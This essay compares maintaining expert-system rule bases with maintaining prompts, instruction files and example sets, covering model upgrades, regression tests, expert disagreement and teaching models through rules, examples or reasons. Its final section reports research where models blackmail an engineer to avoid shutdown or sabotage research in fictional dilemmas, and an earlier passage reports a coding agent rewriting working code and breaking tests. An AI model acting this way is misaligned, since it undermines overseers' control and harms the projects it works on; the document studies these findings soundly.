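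Even a rule base that was easy to correct could become unusable when the software around it changed. PEIRS went out of use in 1995, after about four years, because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments. Connecting to a laboratory's existing software is still a major issue whenever Pacific Knowledge Systems installs its product.

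## Do prompts and example sets need the same upkeep?

Changing a rule takes much less work with a language model than it did with an expert system. XCON's maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in its programming language. If the clothing company decides to apologize for storm delays after all, the head of customer service can type that into the prompt or rewrite the sample reply about a storm.

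When a program has to enforce a rule exactly, a language model can help translate the rule into code. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) used one, with people reviewing its work, to help turn 184 rules that developers had written in plain English into checks a computer could run.

Prompts and example sets are easy to edit, but they still need upkeep because the task changes and providers replace their models. Examples and instructions also affect one another, and it is hard to tell which example caused a bad reply.

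### How instruction files grow

The best records of this upkeep come from software projects that use coding agents, programs in which a language model edits a project's code. Developers give these agents instructions in a text file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. The files contain mainly instructions, though many include examples, so they are better evidence about prompts in general than about example sets.

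*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files. Depending on the agent, developers had changed 59 to 67 percent of them more than once. The typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the typical change for every agent deleted fewer than 15. The researchers also read 100 changes made after the files were created. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones, and at most 19 removed any.

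Other studies found less activity. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that 40.4 percent of 448 files had only one recorded change and that a typical file had a single maintainer. They may have missed changes because their records came from a dataset of code contributions by AI agents. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of company projects in which 73.8 percent of the files had never been modified.

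*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed when someone cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. These files then grew again, faster than before.

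The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If instructions were mostly deleted because they had become outdated, older ones should have been deleted more often. Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one might bring back a problem nobody remembers. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions included a reason.

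Chakrabarti tested this explanation by having language models maintain prompts for 51 rounds, inferring hidden requirements from failure reports. When the models didn't record their reasons, they ended up with about three times as many instructions as the reference prompt. When they could add a comment to each instruction saying which failure had led to it, they ended up with only 1.4 percent more than the reference. The model that carried out the tasks never received the comments. With or without comments, the prompts satisfied only 44 percent of the requirements.

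### When the task changes

One of the clothing company's sample replies tells a customer that the company can resend a parcel "for the usual postage". If the company starts resending parcels for free, the model would still learn the old practice from that reply. The company could easily find and change a written rule about postage, but here the charge is a detail in a reply about a wrong address. With 50 examples, someone would have to reread them all after each policy change.

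Xu and Wu tested how coding agents handle outdated instructions. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another, as if the team had changed its practice and forgotten to update the file. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Xu and Wu think agents follow the file because they receive it as an instruction and the code only as information, and developers train models to give instructions priority.

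They then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

That solution assumes the code is right, but sometimes the file is right and the code is wrong. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and found that the code already broke 33 of them when they were written. Many of these rules described code the team wanted but didn't have. An agent told to follow the existing code could therefore copy a habit the team was trying to end.

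Outdated details may be less common than these experiments suggest. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found apparently outdated references in 23.0 percent of 356 projects, but these made up only 1.27 percent of all the references they checked. One of them inspected 50 of these apparently outdated references and confirmed that 32 were outdated. Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2 percent of mentions of files and folders were wrong, compared with 3.5 percent in the same projects' documentation for people. Developers fixed 61 percent of the mentions that became outdated, mostly in the same change that made them wrong.

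But a program can check whether a folder exists, while the clothing company has no equally simple way to check whether a reply about postage still reflects its policy.

### When the model is replaced

A rule base gives the same answers until someone changes it or the software that runs it. A prompt can start to produce different answers without anyone editing it, because the provider may update or retire the model.

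*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023), an early study, used five OpenAI models released over 18 months to test four prompts for classifying online comments as toxic or not. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the combinations of prompt and model update. A plain instruction lost accuracy in 75 percent of updates, compared with 45 percent for the same instruction with two examples. Examples may therefore make a prompt less dependent on a particular model, though the study covered only one kind of task and the models are now very old.

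Later models are far more capable, but upgrades still make some answers worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on 900 questions and tasks, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points. However, the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the tasks, meaning that the success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. It did reliably better on another 11.3 percent. The researchers chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so these shares may be higher than for everyday work.

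The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the average by 3.9 points, but the drop almost vanished when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A customer would probably not notice an extra line break in a reply, but a program extracting a refund amount from that reply might fail.

The effect of a model upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested two prompts for grading how well a passage answers a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, one prompt's agreement with human grades fell from 56 to 36 percent on one dataset. Agreement rose from 39 to 45 percent with the other prompt, which split the judgment into a series of questions. An organization therefore can't rely on a newer model's reputation or on results someone else got with a different prompt.

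Many developers seem to switch models without much testing. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82 percent came after the old model had shut down. Many of those applications had not visibly broken, but some had failed without an error message, including one that identified every animal's breed as "Golden Retriever". Only 4.5 percent of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, though some developers may have tested without saying so.

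Kim also found that applications that relied only on prompts typically needed six new lines of code, while the few that used fine-tuned models needed 693. The file of examples can be reused, but someone has to train the new model on it and test the result.

A prompt may need a lot of checking even if only a few lines change. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the company Tursio took a couple of months the first time it moved its prompts to a new model. Once it had a set of tests and a fixed procedure, the work took a couple of weeks.

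### Testing a new model on 200 old complaints

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check that nothing broke, much as ripple-down rules used cornerstone cases. Suppose the clothing company has stored 200 complaints, and someone has judged whether the current model's reply to each is acceptable. The company switches to a new model, keeps the prompt, and judges the new replies by the same standard. Say each model gives acceptable replies to 170 of the 200 complaints, or 85 percent.

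| Type of complaint | Cases | Old model right | New model right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 90 | 74 | 82 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong or faulty item | 60 | 50 | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| Damage in the wash | 30 | 28 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Injury or safety risk | 20 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 170 | 14 | 14 |

The new model handles late parcels better, but it gets only 35 percent of the safety complaints right, down from 90 percent. Perhaps it no longer passes them to the safety team. The 14 improvements cancel out the 14 new mistakes, so a manager who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

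Some of the 28 changes could be due to chance, because a model can answer the same complaint differently each time. But if the two models were equally good at safety complaints, each changed case would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of all 11 getting worse would be (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048.

Xu and Wu found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 instruction-following tasks. In a single run of each model, the newer one got 32 tasks right that the older one had failed and failed 31 that the older one had got right, which suggested a tiny improvement. Over 50 runs, the average fell by 2 points, with 32 tasks reliably better and 40 reliably worse.

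Across all their comparisons, only half of the questions with newly wrong answers in a single run had reliably got worse. A single run also caught only 43 percent of the questions that had reliably got worse. The company should therefore run important cases several times with each model, including cases where the first run showed no change.

Grouping cases by type also helps. In Ma and colleagues' tests on discussions among programmers, 90 percent of the new mistakes concerned toxic discussions, which made up less than half of the set. They recommend testing such groups separately, because individual answers change too often and the overall average hides too much. But someone has to choose the groups, and if the company had counted safety complaints as "faulty items", it could have missed the problem.

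*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that works in general for predicting which correct answers will become wrong after an upgrade. This makes it hard to save work by rerunning only the cases that an upgrade is likely to break.

### When examples and instructions affect one another

With ripple-down rules, a correction could change only cases that one rule had decided, but an example added to a prompt can affect any case. Suppose the company adds an example reply that explains a storm delay without apologizing. The model might follow it only for storms, or it might stop apologizing for any late parcel, including those that sat in the warehouse for a week. The company therefore needs to rerun its 200 cases after adding an example as well as after changing the model.

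Good additions to a fine-tuning set can also have unexpected effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data to a training set can strengthen the effect of bad data already in it.

Instructions can also conflict with each other. Many software projects keep a separate instruction file for each coding agent, and Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject from different files. In 16.1 percent of pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, one project's files specified two different tools for checking code formatting. Shanto and colleagues note that some of the differences may be intentional, since none of the pairs was flatly contradictory and half applied to different parts of a project.

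Contradictions within a single prompt can go unnoticed for a long time. *Arbiter* (2026) describes Claude Code receiving instructions both to always use a certain tool and never to use it. The model follows one of them, so nothing visibly fails. In guidance quoted in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. XCON's language also selected among competing rules, but it used fixed preferences that an engineer could learn.

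Asking a model to report conflicts may help. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files, Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies when it wasn't asked to. The sentence that gave priority to the code also included an instruction to list any inconsistencies, and both agents did so in every run.

Even compatible instructions can interfere with one another when there are too many, as Yang and colleagues found with prompts that stated 19 requirements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions at once. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply.

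Those instructions only told the models to include particular words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also used simple instructions, and it acknowledges that it did not test if-then rules. A complaints policy consists mostly of such rules, so these studies don't show how many a model could follow reliably.

### Finding the faulty example

When R1 made a mistake, McDermott could find the rule responsible and change it. A language model's reply may depend on all the examples together and on the model's prior.

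If the examples are in the prompt, a quick test is to remove one and see whether the mistake goes away. This can fail when two examples have the same fault. For example, if two of the company's replies offer a discount it no longer gives, the model may still offer the discount after either one is removed, so both look harmless. The company would have to remove them together.

Chakrabarti points out that a thorough check has to cover every combination of instructions. Four examples have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which the company could easily test. The 39 instructions in a typical coding file have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

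With a fine-tuned model, each test also requires another round of training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate an example's effect without retraining, a field known as data attribution. Its best-known tools, influence functions, calculate how the model's weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less, and how that shift would change a particular output. Each example gets a score, which a person can use to decide which examples to read first.

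However, the scores can be wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on large networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), other studies found that the estimates can match only weakly the actual effect of removing examples from a language model's training data or changing how much they count.

An example may also score highly because it shares the wrong feature with the case under investigation, as *Under the Influence* (2026) warns. For instance, if the model wrongly offers a discount on a shrunken jumper, the method might pick out a good reply about wool instead of the reply that offered a discount. Different methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture.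 It adds that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claim.

These methods are therefore more useful for suggesting which examples might be causing a problem than for proving which one is. To confirm that an example is the cause, the company would still have to remove it, retrain the model and rerun its tests. With only 50 examples, having someone read them all may be quicker, although a reader can miss an example that looks fine on its own and misleads the model only in combination with others.

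Recording why each example is there would make that reading easier. In a small test on instruction files from 11 projects, Chakrabarti had a model remove unnecessary instructions. Some files included comments that another model had reconstructed from the project's history, and others did not. With the comments, the model deleted 17 percent of a file instead of 6 percent, and agents using the shortened files met 44.2 percent of the requirements instead of 37.6 percent. The clothing company could keep a similar note beside each sample reply, such as "added after the March storm, to stop apologies for the weather", and leave the note out of the prompt.

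## Whose expertise gets recorded, and who judges the result?

The clothing company takes its complaints policy from one person, the head of customer service, but other employees also know something about complaints. The staff who answer the phones hear how customers react to an apology, and the warehouse supervisor knows which delays the company could have prevented. If the company asked all of them what to write to a customer whose parcel got stuck in a storm, they would probably give different answers. Whoever prepares the rules or examples decides whose answer the program will give, often without realizing it.

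### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories, and published *Engineering Knowledge* in 1993. Díaz and Smith (2024) explain in *What Makes An Expert?* that Forsythe found the engineers thought of knowledge as rules that hold in any context. On that view, it matters little which expert supplies the rules, and the engineers commonly consulted one expert or a small group.

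*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy, lists the contrasts Forsythe drew between engineers and social scientists. Four of them are directly relevant to whose expertise a program ends up with.

| | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Where knowledge is | In the expert's mind | Also in the culture and organization around the expert |
| Who has it | Experts have it and novices lack it | It depends on the situation and the culture |
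| How people reason | By formal rules | In ways that vary with their social setting |
| How to find out what people know | Interview them | Watch them at work and compare that with what they say |

Suppose the head of customer service tells an engineer that the company never refunds express fees after a storm. The phone staff may refund them anyway whenever a customer calls twice. If the engineer interviews only the head, they will write a rule against refunds and miss the exception, which they would hear about by spending a day with the phone staff. Readers can't tell from the finished rule whether the rest of the department follows it.

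Forsythe also tried to help engineers do better. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, described pitfalls they had seen in interviews with experts. Some came from poor interviewing technique and others from how the engineers thought about the task. Bruce Buchanan had helped build MYCIN, so this criticism came partly from inside the field.

Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, warned that even an engineer who knows the expert's field well may share the expert's biases. Neither of them will then question a biased rule, and it can cause trouble for years. Forsythe argued that system builders' unexamined ideas about what counted as knowledge also contributed to brittleness, because they helped set the limits at which a program failed. The builders themselves regarded these failures as a purely technical problem.

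### The engineers' side

The AI researchers Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits argued in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (1993) that any description of the world inside a computer is a stand-in for the real thing. Only the thing itself would be perfectly accurate, so in describing the natural world, they wrote, "we must inevitably lie, by omission at least." A program that reasons broadly enough from such a description will eventually reach a wrong conclusion, even if its logic is sound.

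They also thought omission was useful, because the world is too complicated to reason about in full and a good description directs attention to the parts that matter for the task. They compared such a description to a strong pair of glasses that brings some things into focus and blurs others.

Their main example compares MYCIN with INTERNIST, another program for medical diagnosis. MYCIN's builders chose rules, so the program represented medicine as a set of links between symptoms and diseases. INTERNIST's builders chose to describe a typical case of each disease and match patients against it. This meant they also had to decide how to group the diseases, and they chose organ systems, with categories such as liver disease and kidney disease. They had to decide which conditions to include as well. Doctors debated whether alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome were diseases, so builders who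 listed either one were taking a side in that debate.

Roy uses this paper to criticize Forsythe. The engineers Forsythe studied worked with if-then rules, so they unsurprisingly thought of knowledge as rules, and other AI researchers were already discussing what representations leave out. This is a fair objection to treating Forsythe's engineers as typical of AI research. It is a weaker defense of the expert systems, because their builders made the selections. Davis and colleagues showed that some selection is unavoidable, but an engineer can still select badly or fail to tell anyone what was dropped.

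Engineers also disagreed about what their job was. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* argues for a "model view", in which the engineer and the expert build a shared model, over a "transfer view", in which the engineer converts the expert's words into a format that only the engineer can read. An expert who can read the model can object to what the engineer left out, but a colleague whom nobody consulted still can't.

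### Two pathologists, one field

Even when experts build a system without an engineer, someone still has to choose the expert. Paul Compton and colleagues reported a natural comparison in a 2006 study of ripple-down rules, a method in which experts correct a running program themselves. Two pathologists covered the same field for sister laboratories. One built 1,036 rules and the other built 9,307.

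No one showed that either rule base was clinically better. The pathologist with nine times as many rules may have written more specific comments for unusual patients, or may have entered the same knowledge in many places, which ripple-down rules sometimes require. The other pathologist may have written fewer rules because they believed family doctors ignore long comments. We can't tell from the rule counts which of these explanations is right. Someone who saw only one rule base could easily have taken it for a record of what pathologists know, though much of it may have reflected how one pathologist liked to work.

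Many developers avoided disagreement among experts. According to d'Agapeyeff, whose company sold software for building expert systems, they widely presumed that experts would differ and that using several at once would complicate a project, though they had almost no experience of trying it. When groups of experts did review a draft together, the reviews were popular and productive as long as the experts kept to discussing particular rules in a familiar context. The company's engineers still often wrote the first draft with a single expert.

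A single expert can also hold contradictory rules of thumb without realizing it until both apply to the same case, as D'Agapeyeff noticed. And an expert's practice may differ from the official rule. One financial institution's program dealt with the estates of people who had died, and the law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than 5,000 pounds. An expert would treat an estate of 5,200 pounds the same way, because the bank already had safeguards for the smaller ones. A program that copies the expert will copy this tolerance too. Someone at the bank should know about it, since another expert might stop at 5,100 pounds and a regulator might not allow any tolerance.

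### Who counts as an expert now

Companies that develop language models now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write demonstrations and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). The companies therefore have to decide who qualifies.

Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that involved experts in building a system, and found that many never defined expertise. The papers rarely drew on the knowledge of people without formal education or professional certification in the field. They also tended to use experts for tasks such as labeling data, which require mainly textbook knowledge. These practices would exclude the warehouse supervisor at the clothing company and use only a small part of what the head of customer service knows.

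The search covered only papers with phrases such as "domain expert" in their titles, so the sample may not be typical. Díaz and Smith had to drop "expert system" as a search term because most of the papers it found hardly discussed any human expert. They also cite research in which different communities of experts labeled the same data differently, and interviews suggesting that AI developers treated workers with knowledge of a field as mere data collectors.

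Even a professional title covers a wide range of experience. A company can truthfully say that physicians graded its model whether it hired mostly residents, who are still training in a specialty, or only more senior physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical language models, had one group of each kind apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Residents made up 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group, and all 45 in the second were more senior. Each group made 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, and the groups' agreement was "substantial but non-uniform".

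### How often physicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. Physicians wrote its rubrics. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, and 34 others, called consensus criteria, apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians also graded 29,511 model responses against the consensus criteria, giving 60,896 grades, or about two per response. Researchers can use these grades to compare physicians with one another and with a model grader.

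The usual measure is macro F1, which is 1 when two graders always agree. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", the F1 score is twice the number of cases where both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each grader gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, so both verdicts have equal weight even if one is much more common.

Suppose two doctors each judge 100 criteria. They both say "met" 70 times and both say "not met" 10 times. They disagree on the other 20, and each doctor says "met" for 10 of those. In total, each doctor says "met" 80 times and "not met" 20 times.

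F1 for "met" = (2 × 70) / (80 + 80) = 0.875

F1 for "not met" = (2 × 10) / (20 + 20) = 0.5

Macro F1 = (0.875 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.69

The doctors agree on 80 percent of the criteria, but their score is only 0.69 because they often disagree about which answers fail. Organizations usually want a grader to catch failures above all.

| Graders compared | F1 score |
|---|---|
| HealthBench physicians with one another, depending on the theme | 0.57 to 0.73 |
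| GPT-4.1 with HealthBench physicians | 0.709 |
| Two physicians grading a Japanese version | 0.756 |

The range for HealthBench physicians comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which found that they disagreed in about 22.5 percent of cases. The Japanese figure comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), where two physicians graded 911 identically worded items and agreed on 75.6 percent. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the physicians' agreement was about 51 percent of the way from chance to perfect. Their total scores for each of 78 cases differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks, so a model could look good or mediocre on a given case depending on which physician graded it.

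Agreement may be lower still on criteria written for a single conversation, but HealthBench's published physician grades cover only criteria shared across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and about 85 percent of the 41,180 criteria it used were written for a single conversation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences between rubrics explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement, and none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference. About 82 percent of the variation was specific to individual cases, and nothing the researchers tested reduced it much. Clearer criteria or better-matched specialists would therefore probably not have helped much. The paper calls the ambiguity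 irreducible, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Some of the unexplained disagreement could be ordinary mistakes, and one way to check would be to have the same physicians regrade the same answers a month later.

The paper suggests that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 reflects disagreement among physicians more than weakness in the model. But a model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another could still be making many avoidable mistakes. Disagreement limits the score, because a grader cannot match two physicians who give opposite verdicts, but that limit is higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. In the example with 100 criteria, a grader that matched the physicians wherever they agreed, and sided with each of them on half of the rest, would score 0.84 against either one. Similarly, the final verdicts in the Japanese study, which settled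 the disputes between its two physicians, scored 0.858 against one and 0.898 against the other.

The final verdicts in the Japanese study were also closer to one physician's than to the other's. Each dispute has to end in one physician's favor, and anyone who later uses the verdicts will see only the outcome.

### Standards that change during grading

Even one person's judgments can conflict, because people revise their standards as they go. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine people who had built products on language models to grade a model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a program that suggested criteria, collected their grades and looked for automatic checks that matched those grades.

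Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model produced such outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

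The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could discover those criteria only by grading. One participant, when asked about entities that appeared in a tweet as hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants chose to grade some outputs before settling on any criteria, and both found this very useful. Another regretted not having done so and thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

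An R1 expert who noticed a missing regulator in a diagram was recalling a fact that was already true, whereas the two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns changed their standard to fit the model's output. That may have been sensible if the original rule was too strict, but they may also have been getting used to poor work. After reading 50 drafts that begin "I'm sorry to hear that", the head of customer service may no longer think the phrase is worth deleting.

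The study also shows that people can agree on the wording of a criterion and mean different things by it. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to leave Nike out of its list if the tweet mentioned it as "#Nike". Another wanted Nike on the list but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades.

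The nine volunteers worked for up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them had not chosen, and they were experts in software rather than in tweets. A specialist with 20 years of practice may have steadier standards. Still, few specialists have spent those years grading a language model's answers, so they may be beginners at it.

### What a few examples do with disagreement

Suppose ten employees at the clothing company handle complaints. Six would apologize for a storm delay and four would not. If the company asks one of them at random to write the model's sample reply about a storm, there is a 40 percent chance that the model gets the minority's practice. If it asks three and goes with the majority, the chance is still one in three, because 40 of the 120 possible groups of three include at least two of the four employees who would not apologize.

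Whichever reply the company uses, with or without an apology, the example doesn't show the model that the vote was close. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* makes the same point about grading. If a test keeps only one correct answer for each case, its users can't tell a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with the minority of physicians. The paper recommends keeping all the labels.

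Averaging helped with Goldberg's psychologists because many of their differences were random errors. But the ten employees reply differently to storm complaints because they follow different policies. A compromise between their two replies, such as an apology followed by a denial of responsibility, might please none of them.

The company could put both kinds of reply in the prompt. A model given one storm reply with an apology and one without might apologize about half the time, or it might apologize based on some difference between the two complaints. If the customer who got the apology happened to write more politely, the model could end up apologizing only to polite customers, a policy none of the ten employees holds.

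If the head of customer service writes all the replies, the examples will be consistent and therefore easier for a model to follow, but they will also include that person's habits. Some of those habits may be the expertise the company wants. Others may be reasonable but personal, like the bank expert's tolerance for estates of 5,200 pounds. With four examples from one writer, neither the model nor a colleague reading them can easily distinguish the two.

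An easy way to find out is to have two or three people answer the same ten complaints separately before anyone chooses the examples. Any of the replies will do as a demonstration if they match. When they differ, the company can ask each writer about that complaint. Some differences will be slips or matters of taste. For the storm complaint, the company would have to choose a policy, or decide that either reply is acceptable and tell the model so in writing.

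## When do rules, examples or explained reasons work best?

Once the clothing company has settled its policy on storm delays, it has to convey it to its model. It can write a rule ("don't apologize for storm delays"), show an example reply to a customer whose parcel a storm delayed, or explain the reason, perhaps that customers distrust an apology for something the company couldn't control. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from experiments that added one kind of guidance to a system and measured what changed.

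### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN's rules were good enough to recommend treatments for infections, so its builders hoped the same rules could teach medical students. They wrote a tutoring program called GUIDON to try this. But the rules omitted much of what a student needed, as Clancey explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article.

One MYCIN rule is not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. The rule works in MYCIN without these facts because they are the same for every child. A student needs them, partly to remember the rule and partly to know when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth may decide to prescribe the drug anyway.

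Some conditions had a purpose that nobody could guess from the rule. The rule that links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis applies only to patients over 17. Its author added the age limit on the assumption that children are not alcoholics, but a student could easily conclude that alcohol affects the risk only in adults. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes a related problem in MYCIN. A rule looked the same whether it recorded a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness), a definition (all E. coli are gram-negative) or a chance pattern at one hospital (E. coli had infected proportionally more left-handed people). Someone who moved the program to another hospital should keep the definition and distrust the pattern, but would have to tell them apart without help.

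Clancey's group later reorganized the knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, and spent many hours with the original authors working out what their rules were for. Physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey described such explanations as rationales made up after the fact. They don't prove that a rule is correct, but they help people later to understand why someone wrote it and to improve it.

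An explanation also has no natural stopping point. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people once it connects to something they already know. Few people need to be told why black teeth are undesirable, so an explanation of this rule can stop there. A language model trained on medical texts probably needs only a few words about the rule. It needs a fuller explanation of reasons that only the company knows, such as its lawyers' view of apologies.

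### Training a model on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this in its Claude models.

The researchers used three tests that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first tried training on demonstrations. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The average rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though the examples closely resembled the test situations.

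Next, they produced new records with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave important decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still never misbehaved in the records, but it was more likely to discuss its values than to ignore the chance to misbehave. Training on these records lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

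In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma instead. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table shows the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
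| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The benefit also carried over to a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior, where the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment. Anthropic had trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on cases like those in a test can therefore hide problems that remain in other situations.

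These results favor explained reasons over bare demonstrations, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the reasons. In one published record, the assistant given the extra instructions also chose to object openly to an unfair decision and to go through the proper channels. The model may have learned better actions from such records, as well as better explanations.

Editing made a large difference too. For the advice examples, Claude wrote a first answer, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers trained a model on the first answers instead, its rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent, barely lower than with no training.

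### Specifications that combine all three

Anthropic's constitution is mostly explanation, but it also has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's own rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. It also illustrates many of its principles with good and bad replies to sample requests.

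So both companies keep firm rules for a few matters and rely on judgment for the rest. Ranking sources settles some conflicts in advance, and stating the ranking can be very effective. One added sentence about whether to trust the code or the documentation made coding agents stop following outdated instruction files in most cases. But a ranking by source can't settle a conflict between two principles from the same source. If the clothing company asks its model to be both honest and encouraging, the ranking doesn't determine how to answer a customer who hopes to rescue a ruined wedding dress. An example reply would help, and so would a reason for preferring honesty, for instance that false hope leads customers to spend money on repairs.

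To see what happens when a specification has a gap, Kutasov and colleagues tested a model on dilemmas that the constitution does not directly mention. They trained the model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the tests, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents made misaligned behavior between 1.3 and 3 times less common than with the documents alone. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration gave the character's reasons as well as its actions. The researchers are unsure whether these details matter, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

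The model learned the facts less well when the researchers turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers. They suspect that models pick up knowledge mainly from documents and learn how to use it from conversations. The improvements from the documents lasted through later training that rewarded the model for good responses.

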